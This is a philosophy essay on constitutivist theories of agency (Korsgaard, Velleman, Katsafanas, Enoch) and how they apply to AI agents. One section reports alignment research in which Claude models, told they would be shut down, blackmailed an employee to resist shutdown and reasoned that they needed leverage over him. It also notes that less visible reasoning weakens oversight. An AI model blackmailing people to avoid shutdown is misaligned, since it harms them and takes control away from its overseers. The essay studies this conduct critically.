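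A goal-generating agent resembles the fox in some ways. Its learning-progress estimates mark certain goals as things to be practised, and it responds without deliberating. But in Korsgaard's account, an animal's instincts are its own principles because they are part of how it keeps itself alive. A fox that stopped seeing rabbits as food would soon starve, whereas MAGELLAN would run just as well if its rule for choosing goals were reversed. That rule serves the engineers' purposes, and the program has no life of its own to maintain.

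Designers could narrow this gap by building a robot that had to find its own electricity and repair itself. If they succeeded, Korsgaard might have to grant that the robot acted. Its actions would still be like the fox's, and she doesn't think a fox is autonomous in the way a person can be.

Eko, the island agent, doesn't fit the comparison well. If the deliberation in its text is real reflection, Eko needs reasons, as humans do, and would need a practical identity to provide them.

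### From my humanity to yours

Even if Eko or anyone else did have to value its own humanity, meaning its nature as a reflective being, it might still not care about anyone else's. Korsgaard concedes that consistency alone won't change this. To be consistent, I may have to admit that your humanity matters to you just as mine matters to me, but yours still need not matter to me.

Her first answer is that reasons are no more private than the meanings of words. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that nobody could have a language that others could not in principle understand, since nothing would then count as using a word wrongly. Korsgaard thinks the same is true of reasons, and that by talking to you I can get my reasons into your deliberation. If I call your name and you keep walking, you are now ignoring me. If you are tormenting me and I ask how you would like it if someone did that to you, you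 realise that you would think he had a reason to stop. You would think so because you are someone, and since I am someone too, you have a reason to stop tormenting me.

This shows that reasons must be communicable, but Korsgaard needs more than that. A swindler may understand his victim's plea perfectly well, and even use it to judge how much more money he can get, without accepting the victim's reason as a reason for himself.

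In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard tries a different argument. When two people arrange to meet, each has to take the other's reasons into account in deciding what they will do together. I can avoid this by refusing to cooperate with you, but I can't refuse to cooperate with my future self. Her example, borrowed from Derek Parfit, is a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He expects to have become a conservative by then, so he signs a contract that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs her to. Korsgaard says he is at war with himself, because he treats his future reasons merely as obstacles. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* replies that a thoroughly good person who foresaw her moral decline might have a duty to take the same precautions.

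Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, examines how Korsgaard gets from the future self to everyone else. As he reconstructs the argument, interacting cooperatively with anyone requires respecting their humanity, and I have to interact with myself. I can't decide to interact only with myself, because who I am isn't settled until I act, so I must respect everybody.

Walden answers with the example of two homesteaders who have just started building. One suggests working together, perhaps on a duplex, but the other would rather work on his own house. His house doesn't exist yet, and its final shape is undecided, but he knows well enough which house he means. In the same way, I can rule out joining forces with Felix before I have finished making myself who I am.

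Walden also compares the argument to the puzzle about baldness. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. Likewise, even if there is no sharp line between the people I have to cooperate with and everyone else, there may still be some people I clearly don't have to cooperate with. He concludes that Korsgaard's argument secures respect only within a small circle around oneself. He thinks it fails because it starts from a kind of agency that a person could apparently achieve alone. He proposes instead that being an agent depends on other people being able to interpret us.

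I think this criticism defeats the argument as he states it. Someone who accepts Korsgaard's account of action can still believe that people have to remain unified agents over time, but needs another reason to think that people owe respect to strangers.

### Acting badly

Korsgaard's account of action also has trouble explaining wrongdoing. If following the categorical imperative is what makes someone an agent, a person who violates it seems not to act at all, and then nobody could blame him. Korsgaard replies that agency is a matter of degree. A bad action is still an action, just as her house with holes in the roof is still a house, but it is defective because it fails to unify its author properly. She borrows from Plato a series of badly governed souls, which live by honour, by prudence, by whatever they happen to want, or by a single obsession.

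Korsgaard's example of the soul that lives by whatever it wants is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, sees a book in a shop window, goes in, and meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he leaves before the beer arrives and is in too much pain to study. Each impulse undercuts the one before, and he accomplishes nothing.

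Jeremy behaves much like the treasure-game program that left the key for the coins. But *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* argues that Jeremy isn't disunified in the sense Korsgaard needs, because he spends the whole evening following his principle of acting on his strongest desire. A much better-organised person could also have had the same evening, if the book had been a rare present for his father and the friend someone he was in love with.

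The reviewer also suspects that "unity" changes meaning. At first, an agent is unified if it has any principle that represents the whole. Later, it needs a richer unity that only the moral law can fully provide. The argument against particularistic willing supports only the first requirement. A republic deliberately divides power between institutions, and no one would call its constitution defective for lacking unity in that respect.

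Pauer-Studer (2017) argues in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* that the reply about degrees also gives a strange picture of evil, since people often plan terrible things carefully and carry them out with great self-control. She finds an inconsistency too. To justify morality, Korsgaard argues that the categorical imperative is the law of an autonomous will, but to explain bad action, she says that the will has adopted the wrong law, which implies that it could have a different one. Korsgaard can reply that the bad person follows the categorical imperative but not the moral law, since she distinguishes the two. But then she needs the step from the categorical imperative to the moral law, and Walden's criticism applies to that step.

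Pauer-Studer would solve the problem by making the categorical imperative a rule of the practice of morality, not of agency as such. A chess player who once moves a pawn sideways has made a mistake, but if she keeps doing it, she has stopped playing chess. On this view, wrongdoers are fully agents, and someone who rejected morality altogether would lose only his standing as a moral agent. This gives up Korsgaard's stronger claim that morality binds people just because they act. David Enoch has questioned whether even that claim would be enough, since one could ask why anybody should care about being an agent.

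### Character files and practical identity

The file SOUL.md describes Eko as naturally curious, but a practical identity also requires valuing oneself under that description. An actor can play a curious man without caring whether he is curious himself. If curiosity were part of Eko's practical identity, Eko would treat it as a source of reasons and count incurious behaviour as falling short, even when curiosity had disadvantages. The identity would also belong to the agent as a whole, so it should affect what Eko does in situations that nobody foresaw when writing the file.

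Researchers at Anthropic have tested something close to this last point. The company trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a document about how Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put older Claude models into fictional dilemmas where an AI could pursue its assigned goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one, the AI learns that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that their primary goal was to serve American interests, that being shut down would prevent this, and that they therefore needed leverage over Kyle. This reasoning is much more single-minded than Jeremy's evening, and it supports Pauer-Studer's point that bad conduct can be well organised.

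The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but the model's rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. They then tried conversations in which a human user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These conversations worked as well as a set of closely matched dilemmas 28 times as large, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

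Giving advice to others would not be expected to teach a model a mere habit of refusing blackmail, so the result suggests that the training changed something more general. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, which is some evidence that they weren't just reciting it.

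Two of their other findings suggest that the models had not fully adopted the description as their own. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A nurse who protected her patients' secrets only when her badge had the right name on it would not be living by her identity as a nurse. After the training on the constitution, models still gave different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think", and this gap persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. In Korsgaard's terms, a model can know a lot about Claude's character without valuing itself as Claude.

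Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging general assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail there, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Lindsey also reports that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the reasons a model gives are a less reliable guide to the principle, if any, that it acts on.

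Narrow effects count against unity but don't disprove it, because people are inconsistent too. A judge may be fair in court and still favour one of her children. If she is ashamed when someone points this out, she evidently values fairness even though she doesn't always practise it. Uniform behaviour wouldn't prove unity either, since a fox also behaves consistently.

Researchers might learn more from how an agent responds when it discovers its own inconsistency. They could show Eko a record of an hour in which it only answered each automatic message with a full stop, and ask whether it had spent the hour well. They could then repeat this with a version of SOUL.md that describes the agent as placid and easily contented. If Eko condemned the idle hour under the original file and approved of it under the second, it would only be comparing its conduct with a text. A more interesting result would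 be for Eko to find fault with the file, amend it, and keep to the amended description after the researchers had restored the original. It might argue, for example, that a character who gets bored easily will give up on experiments that a curious one would finish.

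## Velleman on action and self-understanding

An agent that amended its description of itself and then kept to it would be acting to fit an idea of who it is. The philosopher J. David Velleman thinks that people do this all the time because they want to understand what they are doing. He explains agency by this wish for self-understanding, which nobody chose to have, whereas Korsgaard explains it by the principles that unify a person.

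### The missing agent

Many philosophers tell a standard story about action. Tom wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen. The desire and the belief cause an intention to go there, which causes his legs to move. In a 1992 paper, "What Happens When Someone Acts?", Velleman objected that Tom himself does nothing in this story. Events in his mind cause other events, and he is only the place where they happen. *Agency and Alienation* quotes Velleman's description of the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

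The standard story can be true even of behaviour that isn't fully a person's own. In one of Velleman's examples, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement but answers his friend's remarks more and more sharply until they part in anger. He later realises that his grievances had hardened over several weeks into a decision to end the friendship. A desire and an intention caused his words, but he may feel that it was his resentment speaking rather than him.

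Velleman's solution starts from what the man failed to do, and runs roughly as follows:

1. In a full action, the agent considers her motives as possible reasons and adds her support to those with the better case.
2. If ordinary causes explain all behaviour, some state of her mind must do this job.
3. It can't be a motive that she could step back from and assess, because whatever did the assessing would then be doing the job instead.
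4. While she deliberates, the only motive she can't step back from is the one that drives deliberation, the motive to act in accordance with reasons.
5. So when that motive adds its force to another one, the agent adds hers.

A sceptic will say that Velleman has only found another mental event. Velleman would answer that a person decides when her motive of self-understanding does its work, just as she digests her lunch when her stomach does. *Agency and Alienation* rejects the search for something in the mind that stands in for the agent, and argues that we should look instead for her place in the world. But Velleman's approach has an advantage when the agent might be a machine, because it specifies what to look for.

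### Doing what makes sense

A motive to act on reasons has no definite aim until one knows what a reason is. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (1996) compares having such a motive to hunting for something described only as "the quarry". He had already proposed an answer in *Practical Reflection* (1989), which argues that practical reasoning is an effort to make one's own conduct intelligible. His later work identifies the motive to act on reasons with a drive towards self-understanding.

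Velleman's book *How We Get Along* (2009) begins with someone who sobs uncontrollably, then gets hold of herself and settles down to have a good cry. In *Special Issue VII*, a symposium by Clark, Schapiro and colleagues (2014) on the book, Velleman explains that grief moves her throughout. Once she settles down, though, she knows what she is crying about and sees crying as what it makes sense to do, which reinforces the grief. If she had been unable to think of any cause, her tears would have tapered off.

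Decisions work in a similar way. Velleman thinks that to decide to do something is to form an expectation of doing it that comes true partly because one has it. At the end of the day, a man who has not yet started to leave potters around his office until he says, "I'm going home." He wants to be at home and also wants to finish some work, but once he expects to leave, he would find staying harder to understand. His drive towards self-understanding therefore gives him a further motive to leave. The expectation still needs help from his other motives. If he wants to finish his work badly enough, he may announce his departure and stay at his desk, which Velleman counts as weakness of will.

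Velleman models reasons for action on reasons for belief. Belief aims at truth, so a man's gold ring is a reason to believe he is married if it indicates that the belief would be true. Action aims at making sense, so a reason for an action is a consideration indicating that the action would make sense. This reverses the usual view that an action makes sense because there are reasons for it. Defining "making sense" in terms of reasons would therefore be circular, so Velleman defines it by causal explanation. An action makes sense to the agent if she can explain it by her motives, habits and other traits.

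Velleman doesn't believe that people do everything for the sake of self-understanding. They close the door to keep warm, for example. He compares self-understanding to efficiency, which people can pursue only while pursuing something else.

Some of his evidence comes from social psychology. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) describes experiments in which researchers made people behave less shyly among strangers by leading them to blame their nerves on something other than shyness. Other researchers changed how harshly people retaliated by changing how angry those people believed they were. Velleman admits such evidence is indirect. It suggests that people tend to act in ways that fit their descriptions of themselves, but this tendency could be common among agents without being what makes them agents.

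### The improvising actor

In *How We Get Along*, Velleman compares an agent to an improvising actor. A method actor works up real grief and then shows it as his character would. An improvising actor also has to make up the part, while keeping it believable. An agent does the same, but he plays himself, in real circumstances. He can stay in character by acting on traits he already has, or by acquiring the traits he portrays, as when a frightened man steadies himself by thinking of himself as brave.

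Tamar Schapiro, a contributor to the symposium, objects that audiences go to the theatre to escape into a story, and that bad acting bores them but doesn't puzzle them. Velleman grants that the analogy is imperfect but replies that an audience can't believe in characters whose behaviour makes no sense.

Velleman also applies the idea to a robot borrowed from Daniel Dennett. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett argues that the self is a useful abstraction, like an object's centre of gravity. His imagined robot turns its adventures into a novel about a character named Gilbert, although there is no self in the machine. Velleman answers that a robot clever enough to base its story on its life could also act to make its story true. For example, it could say that it was going into a closet, ask people not to lock the door, and then roll in.

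Suppose that one of the robot's programs directs it to fetch batteries from the closet, while another directs it to fetch a book from the library. If neither program is much stronger, the storytelling program can settle where the robot goes by writing "I'm heading for the library", because the robot tends to follow its story. The storytelling program chooses the continuation that makes the most sense given the robot's situation and the programs competing for control. Velleman concludes that the storytelling program decides for reasons and that the robot is an autonomous agent.

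Velleman even says that the robot has as much free will as a human being. Before it decides, it could truthfully announce any of several destinations, because it would go to whichever one it announced. Kant would call this the freedom of a turnspit, since earlier events may still determine which announcement the robot makes.

### An aim nobody chose

Engineers would have given the robot its disposition to make its life and its story match. The robot couldn't have chosen this disposition, because without it the robot couldn't have chosen anything. Velleman thinks the same is true of people and their aim of understanding themselves. If he is right, a built-in highest aim doesn't by itself prevent a machine from governing itself, because every agent has one.

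The important question is how the aim regulates the agent's other aims. A fixed aim of making paper clips would turn everything else into a means to paper clips, but the aim of self-understanding leaves a person free to care about paper clips, music or her children for their own sake. It affects what she does through her own view of what she wants and what she is like, so when it makes the difference between two actions, her understanding of herself has helped to decide what she does.

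MAGELLAN's learning-progress rule resembles this aim in some respects. The program didn't choose the rule, and the rule ranks above its particular goals without being one of them. MAGELLAN also predicts its own performance, but it adjusts its predictions to fit its behaviour, never the reverse. If it predicts that it will succeed at growing plants 55% of the time and then succeeds only 30% of the time, it will lower its estimate, but having expected to do better gives it no inclination to do better. Nor does it represent itself as an agent with motives. It only has estimates of its competence at various goals.

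Adding a program that printed "I'm growing plants because I'm improving at it" would bring MAGELLAN closer to Velleman's robot only if the sentences influenced what MAGELLAN did next. Describing Dennett's view, Ismael (2006) compares people's stories about themselves to the smoke from an engine, which an observer might mistake for the power that drives it.

Velleman may have described only one way to build an agent. *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (Walden, 2018) discusses the philosopher Elijah Millgram's suggestion that the structure of action is an engineering problem with many possible solutions. Asking which control structure is essential to action would then be like asking which programming style is essential to computer programs. If Millgram is right, MAGELLAN's lack of self-understanding doesn't prove that it isn't an agent, though we would still need another account of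 how it could be one.

### Stories written on the island

Eko, the language-model agent on the island, is much more like Velleman's robot. It writes down what it has done and uses those notes to choose its next activity. Agent 12, for example, drew a sailboat as "a nautical companion to the anchor" it had drawn earlier. The hourly resets don't count against Eko, because Velleman thinks that people tell many small, unconnected stories about themselves and don't need a single life story to be agents.

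Some of Eko's notes affect behaviour, since erasing them changed what the agents could do. But those notes were about rocks, throws and towers, and Velleman's theory requires an agent's description of *itself* to guide its behaviour. Agent 10's cancelled juggling record is better evidence of that. The agent corrected its account to fit what it had done, then juggled again to earn a record it could truthfully claim.

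However, a language model may meet this requirement too easily, because it produces each word based on the text so far. Once agent 9 had written "Today I want to do something more personal", a personal project was likely to follow, whether or not the sentence reported a motive. Velleman's robot describes programs that are competing for control, and his improvising actor expresses motives he really has. Cloos and colleagues don't identify what causes Eko's behavior, so it is unclear whether its sentences describe those causes or only sound like the explanations people give.

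In its seventeenth hour, agent 9 built a spiral galaxy out of blocks, wrote "Resting on the edge of my galaxy", and then answered a series of automatic messages with full stops. A human reader can understand this as resting. But the agent might have been falling into an idle loop anyway, in which case what it wrote made the behaviour understandable to readers but did not help cause it.

Researchers could test whether an agent tries to understand itself or only produces a plausible account. Suppose a script the agent wrote contains an error that makes it knock down its own tower, and its log records the collapse without explaining it. An agent that only wanted a plausible account might write that it had wanted a fresh start. An agent that wanted to understand itself would have reason to search its files, find the error and correct both the script and the log. Neither result would be conclusive.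 A coding assistant may pass because it looks for bugs out of habit, and an agent that fails may still want to understand itself, since people also accept false explanations of their own behaviour, as the experiments on shyness and anger suggest.

### Bafflement and villainy

One objection to Velleman is that people often act while baffled by themselves. In Schapiro's example, a teacher sits down to mark a stack of papers and finds an hour later that she has only browsed the web, answered emails and shopped. She might naturally say, "I don't know what I've been doing!" Yet she seems to have been acting, since she wrote replies and chose things to buy. Velleman welcomes the example because he thinks weakness of will involves this failure of self-understanding. He can add that she understood each purchase even though she doesn't understand how she spent the hour.

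A teacher who knows herself better is a harder case for Velleman. As Schapiro points out in the symposium by Clark and colleagues, people can predict their own weakness of will. If this teacher always puts off marking, shopping is in character for her, and marking the papers promptly would be a surprise. Velleman's theory then seems to give her a reason to shop. He could reply that marking makes more sense given everything she wants, including her wish to be finished. That may be true of many procrastinators, but for some, depending on their motives, putting off the work may make the most sense.

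A related objection is that self-understanding is too weak to support morality. Velleman admires a passage in the psychologist Prescott Lecky's posthumous 1945 book, which claims that a boy who thinks of himself as a poor speller misspells words for the same reason he refuses to steal, which is to be true to his idea of himself. Velleman considers this exaggerated but hopes it is partly right. By the same reasoning, though, a boy who thinks of himself as a thief has a reason to steal. A consistent villain who knows exactly what he wants may understand himself better than a decent person with divided loyalties.

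Velleman replies that people find it easier to understand themselves when others understand them too. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *How We Get Along*, he thinks honest cooperation is a simpler and more reliable way to be intelligible. People who share familiar routines, such as buying and selling, know what to make of one another, whereas a swindler has to keep track of two stories. Velleman argues that this puts pressure on communities, in the very long run, to develop ways of life that increasingly resemble morality.

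In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman argues that incompatible moralities can each bind the members of their own communities, although these moralities are all variations on the same themes.

This reply gives the villain little reason to reform. Pressure on a whole community over centuries needn't affect what makes sense for one of its members today, and he may belong to a gang whose members understand him perfectly. In a corrupt office, the honest employee may be the one nobody can make sense of. Similarly, if researchers put two agents on the same island and gave one of them a persona file describing it as a vandal, knocking down the other's towers might make perfect sense to that agent.

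## Nietzschean constitutivism and open-ended learning

Paul Katsafanas agrees with Velleman that every action has an aim nobody chose, but he thinks this aim is to overcome difficulty. He takes the idea from Friedrich Nietzsche and defends it in his book *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013). Machine learning researchers often train agents on goals that are neither too easy nor too hard for them, and such an agent might seem to have the aim that Katsafanas finds in human action.

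### The will to power

Nietzsche wrote that everything people do expresses a "will to power". Katsafanas, in *The Problem of Normative Authority in Kant, Hegel, and Nietzsche*, interprets this as seeking and overcoming resistance to one's ends, although the phrase suggests domination. For example, a runner enters a twenty-six-mile race because five miles would be too easy and two hundred impossible. Chess players look for opponents at about their own level or slightly above.

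The argument that this aim gives everyone reasons runs roughly as follows:

1. If all actions have a certain aim, and having it is part of what makes them actions, then the aim sets a standard of success for them.
2. Drives motivate all human action.
3. A drive seeks its own expression in some activity, not just an end state.
4. Expressing a drive means continually meeting and overcoming resistance to that activity.
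5. So all human action aims at meeting and overcoming resistance.
6. Anyone who has an aim has some reason to fulfil it, though other reasons may outweigh this one.
7. So everyone who acts has some reason to prefer ends that offer resistance.

*Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism* (Robertson, 2017) illustrates the first step with chess. If moving the pieces counts as playing chess only when you are trying to checkmate your opponent, then you have played unsuccessfully if you fail to checkmate them. You can give up chess but not action, although critics dispute whether this makes the standard for action binding.

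Katsafanas (2013) distinguishes drives from ordinary desires in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*. Seeing an ice cream shop on a hot day may make you want ice cream, but a drive doesn't need a stimulus, and it recurs throughout a person's life. It also changes how the person sees things. An aggressive man sees a distracted cashier as snubbing him, so his anger seems warranted. The drive's aim is aggressive activity, while the cashier is only its object and could have been replaced by someone else.

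A person can aim to overcome resistance only while pursuing some other goal, because nothing can resist her until she wants something. Katsafanas therefore calls overcoming resistance a higher-order aim, which concerns how she pursues her other goals and doesn't compete with them. He thinks this aim is present in every action but has only a minor influence on most. It doesn't give people a reason to make everything harder, for instance by cutting off a limb, because they seek only the resistance that is part of what they are doing.

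### Testing values against the aim

Katsafanas sides with Hegel, who argued that no specific duties follow from Kant's idea of a will that is a law to itself. If everyone kept money left with them for safekeeping, people would stop making deposits. But Hegel saw no contradiction in a world without deposits unless one already assumes that deposits should exist.

Katsafanas uses the will to power to test values that people already have. Suppose Paolo values complacency and thinks people should be content with what they have achieved. This value implies that there is reason to avoid challenges, but the will to power, which is an aim of all his actions, gives him a reason to seek them. He has to give up the value because he can't give up the aim.

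On this account, people are autonomous to the extent that they act on values they have critically assessed in this way. Nietzsche compares someone who is a Christian out of habit to a man who drinks wine because he was born where people make it. Such a person might choose all his own goals and still not be autonomous, because he has never examined the values behind them.

Kant would not call the result autonomy, since for him even an inclination that everyone shared would be a contingent fact about them. Katsafanas relies on inescapability to give norms their authority, which Kant thought only the form of law could do.

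The test also has an internal problem, which Silk points out in a review of *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*. Katsafanas says that other values can outweigh the reason to seek resistance. For example, self-preservation gives you a stronger reason to keep your hand out of a fire than the challenge gives you to hold it there. But he also says that a value conflicts with the will to power, and must be rejected, if it supports an action that the will to power opposes. By that definition, self-preservation would have to be rejected. Silk suggests that a value should count as conflicting only if it opposes the will to power in a wide enough range of circumstances. This would probably save self-preservation while ruling out complacency.

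### Approval that survives the facts

Katsafanas thinks action has another constitutive aim, which he calls agential activity. A person achieves it when she approves of what she is doing and would still approve if she knew what had moved her to do it. According to Ferrero's (2015) review of *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, Katsafanas thinks reflection alone is not enough. Someone who reflects may be able to stop a motive from determining what she does, but there is evidence that she can't stop it from influencing the reflection itself.

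Katsafanas borrows an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, in which a jealous mother sees her son's wife as vulgar and juvenile. Suppose that, after careful thought, the mother leaves her daughter-in-law out of a family party because she thinks her manners would embarrass the guests. If the mother would be ashamed to learn that jealousy had made those manners look childish, her approval of her own decision isn't stable, however long she deliberated.

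Leffler (2016) objects in *The Foundations of Agency* that people's values are too fickle for this condition to rely on. If the mother would excuse her jealousy on some days and condemn it on others, it is hard to say whether her approval is stable.

Katsafanas also uses this condition to argue that people must pursue power as fully as they can. Silk reconstructs the argument like this:

1. In acting, a person aims to approve of her action in full knowledge of what caused it.
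2. The will to power is among the causes of every action.
3. So in acting, she commits herself to approving of the will to power.
4. Nobody can justifiably approve of an aim and decline to fulfil it to the maximum.
5. So in acting, she commits herself to seeking as much power as possible.

Silk doubts the third and fourth steps. A doctor can be glad that she went to medical school and still deplore the spite towards a classmate that drove her to apply. And someone can reasonably approve of making money without approving of making as much as possible. Ferrero adds that having an aim doesn't guarantee achieving it. A pessimist could find her own endless striving pointless and accept that she will never fully approve of anything she does. These objections leave people with some reason to seek challenges, but no commitment to seek the greatest ones.

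### Choosing goals by difficulty

Engineers want a steady supply of challenges because an agent learns little from goals it always reaches and gets no useful feedback from goals it never reaches. In 2019, POET generated obstacle courses for simulated walkers and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard. ULEE, which Pappalardo presented in January 2026, searches for suitable goals within each environment.

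ULEE trains a learner in small grid worlds with several rooms, where objects change according to rules that differ from world to world. A goal is usually a certain number of objects of each kind. In each new world, training goes as follows:

1. A separate program, the goal-search policy, explores the world, and ULEE records some of the states it reaches as candidate goals.
2. A neural network predicts how difficult each candidate would be for the learner.
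3. ULEE keeps the candidates with a difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9 and picks one of them at random. If there are none, it picks from the whole list.
4. The learner makes a series of attempts and receives a reward when it reaches the goal. Nothing tells it what the goal is, so it has to work this out from its rewards.
5. ULEE updates the learner to earn more reward and the network to predict difficulty better. It rewards the goal-search policy for reaching states that the network rates as difficult.

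The difficulty of a goal g is

d(g) = 1 − the learner's expected success rate at g over its last K attempts

Suppose the learner has ten attempts, of which the last four count. If it fails the first six and then succeeds in three of the last four, the measured difficulty is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Pappalardo ignores the early attempts because the learner is supposed to use them to explore. Someone who looked only at those attempts would think the goal was impossible.

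Leila, the nurse who stopped making progress in sign language, would fare better under this rule than under MAGELLAN's learning-progress rule. At 40% success, sign language has a difficulty of 0.6 and stays in the range however long she is stuck. Her typing, at 95% success, falls outside the range. But the rule would also keep a goal that depended on a coin toss, since its difficulty would stay at 0.5 no matter how much she practiced.

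Pappalardo tested the trained learner on tasks it had not seen. Within 20 attempts, it reached more than twice as many goals as either random behaviour or a learner trained by an earlier method, DIAYN. Its average score rose up to threefold over 30 attempts at a task. When Pappalardo replaced the goal-search policy with random exploration, learners adapted a little at first and then stopped improving. The learner still could not solve the hardest tasks, and in two of the three sets it scored zero on 60% of the tasks.

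### Does the learner seek resistance?

Katsafanas and Pappalardo both judge goals by how challenging they are rather than by whether they are completed. A runner who finds marathons easy will look for something harder, and ULEE stops choosing a goal once the learner has mastered it.

A chess player both seeks out a strong opponent and tries to win, but ULEE splits these roles between two programs. The goal-search policy earns more reward when it finds goals that the learner would fail at. The learner earns reward by reaching goals, and earns less the longer it takes. So if an open door and a locked door both led to the goal, training would favour the open door.

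One could reply that the system as a whole does both. Katsafanas allows that people can aim at power without knowing it, because of drives that are only parts of them. This reasonably describes ULEE during training. After training, however, Pappalardo tests and uses only the learner. The learner met resistance in training, but nothing in it seeks more, much as a pupil whose teacher always set hard problems may choose easy ones after the course.

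Like ULEE, a person's drives are indifferent to their particular objects, as the aggressive man's anger at the cashier shows. But each drive has its own kind of activity, and people also want some ends for their own sake. A composer who is stuck on a string quartet wouldn't be satisfied with an equally hard crossword, and she also wants the quartet to exist. ULEE has no such basis for preferring one goal in the range to another. Pappalardo decided what could count as a goal, and when he defined goals by the exact layout of the grid instead of the number of objects, the learner adapted less well to new tasks in the same kind of world.

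Some of the island agents look more like Nietzsche's strivers. Agent 10, for example, raised its juggling target from ten cycles to fifty. Researchers could test whether such an agent wants the challenge by removing the line about getting bored easily from its persona file, then adding a command that takes it straight to the top of the Spire. An agent that only wanted to be at the top would use the command, but one that wanted to climb would ignore it. Even then, the agent might refuse only because mountaineers in its training data refuse such shortcuts.

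Researchers could test for stable approval with the potion game, in which several language models favoured the potion at the top of the list. In some runs, they would tell a model that the list order had influenced its choice. In others, they would tell it that it had chosen the potion because the recipe looked hard. The model would then choose again. If its approval depended on what had caused its choice, it should reconsider after the first explanation but not necessarily after the second. If it changed its choice after both, it might only be deferring to the researchers.

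### The wish for an easy life

Much of what people do seems to aim at ease, such as taking lifts, buying dishwashers and watching undemanding television. Katsafanas replies that even someone loafing in front of a sitcom has to follow the programme, hold himself up on the couch and resist the desire to do something else. He also argues that a small action can get its aim from a larger one. Moving a pen across a page isn't hard, for example, but it may be part of writing a difficult paper.

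Silk rejects both replies. The viewer could be lying down with his head at the perfect angle, happy to let his eyes close. And if every part of a challenging action aims at resistance, the claim becomes trivial, because living a life is itself a challenging action and everything a person does is part of it.

*Normativity and the Will to Power* adds that resistance may accompany every action without being what the action aims at. The paper compares resistance to energy, which every action probably uses, though using energy isn't what makes something an action. Leffler argues that ordinary desires explain many of Katsafanas's cases better than drives do, and that some actions aim at less resistance.

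Counting the effort of sitting on a couch as resistance makes it easier to claim that all action involves resistance, but makes the claim less interesting. A robot arm would meet that much resistance whenever it lifted a cube. Katsafanas can say that the aim comes in degrees and that running a marathon fulfils it better than watching a sitcom. But he then has to explain why people should fulfil it to a higher degree, and his argument for that was the one about approval.

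### Agents without drives

According to Ferrero, Katsafanas cites psychological evidence that people are most satisfied by challenges "neither too easy nor beyond their capacities". That may be true, but it doesn't show that drives motivate everything people do, because people who enjoy challenges might also enjoy an afternoon in the sun.

Katsafanas accepts that his premise is a contingent fact about human beings. He says that "we might have evolved differently", without drives, and that different norms would then apply to us. Ferrero finds this too parochial for a theory of ethics, since it would leave open how we should deal with rational agents who lacked the will to power.

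An artificial agent could reason well but have no drives. Katsafanas's argument would then give it no reason to seek challenges, even if challenges were the best way to train it. Using a difficulty score to filter its goals wouldn't be enough to give it a drive, because a drive has to arise without prompting and make certain actions look warranted to the agent, and a filtering rule does neither.

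### Terrible challenges

Overthrowing a government or getting away with murder can be extremely difficult, so the will to power might seem to give people reason to attempt them. Katsafanas answers that most people also hold values that forbid them, and that artistic and intellectual work offers just as much resistance. Ferrero replies that Katsafanas gives no argument that the resistance is equal. If murder turned out to offer more resistance, someone might have reason to revise the values that forbid it. Katsafanas also doesn't explain what to say to people who never held those values.

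Silk takes an example of such a person from the philosopher Susan Wolf. JoJo, a dictator's son, wholeheartedly endorses his father's sadistic values. Oppressing a country gives him plenty of resistance to overcome. If he knew exactly how his upbringing had shaped him and still approved of what he did, he would apparently also meet Katsafanas's condition of stable approval.

Selecting goals by difficulty also fails to rule out harmful ones. If an engineer let a system like ULEE choose its goals on a hospital's computer network, a break-in that succeeded half the time would fall in the middle of the difficulty range the system selects for.

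## Whether the aims of agency bind

Korsgaard, Velleman and Katsafanas argue that nobody can act without aiming at, respectively, self-constitution, self-understanding or the overcoming of resistance. Even if one of them is right, a burglar could still ask why he should care how well he achieves that aim. David Enoch's 2006 paper "Agency, Shmagency" turned this question into the best-known objection to constitutivism. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without the aim that constitutivists think every agent has. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, quotes the shmagent's reply to Korsgaard: "Perhaps I can't act without aiming at self-constitution, but why should I act?"

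### The rules of chess

Enoch compares agency to chess. The rules and aim of the game give a player no reason to do anything unless she has a reason to play. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, illustrates this with a game in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct chess move, but the player should leave. Enoch's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The standards of an activity give someone reasons only if she has a reason to take part in it.
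2. Acting is an activity, and the constitutivist has described its standards correctly.
3. So those standards give someone reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent.
4. The standards can't supply that reason themselves, because they have no force for her until she has it.
5. So at least one reason doesn't come from the nature of action, and constitutivism can't explain all reasons.

Enoch allows that people may have a reason to be agents, but he claims that constitutivists would have to find that reason outside the nature of agency. The shmagent could even believe that morality binds everyone, and doubt only that the nature of action explains why.

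### Asking from inside and from outside

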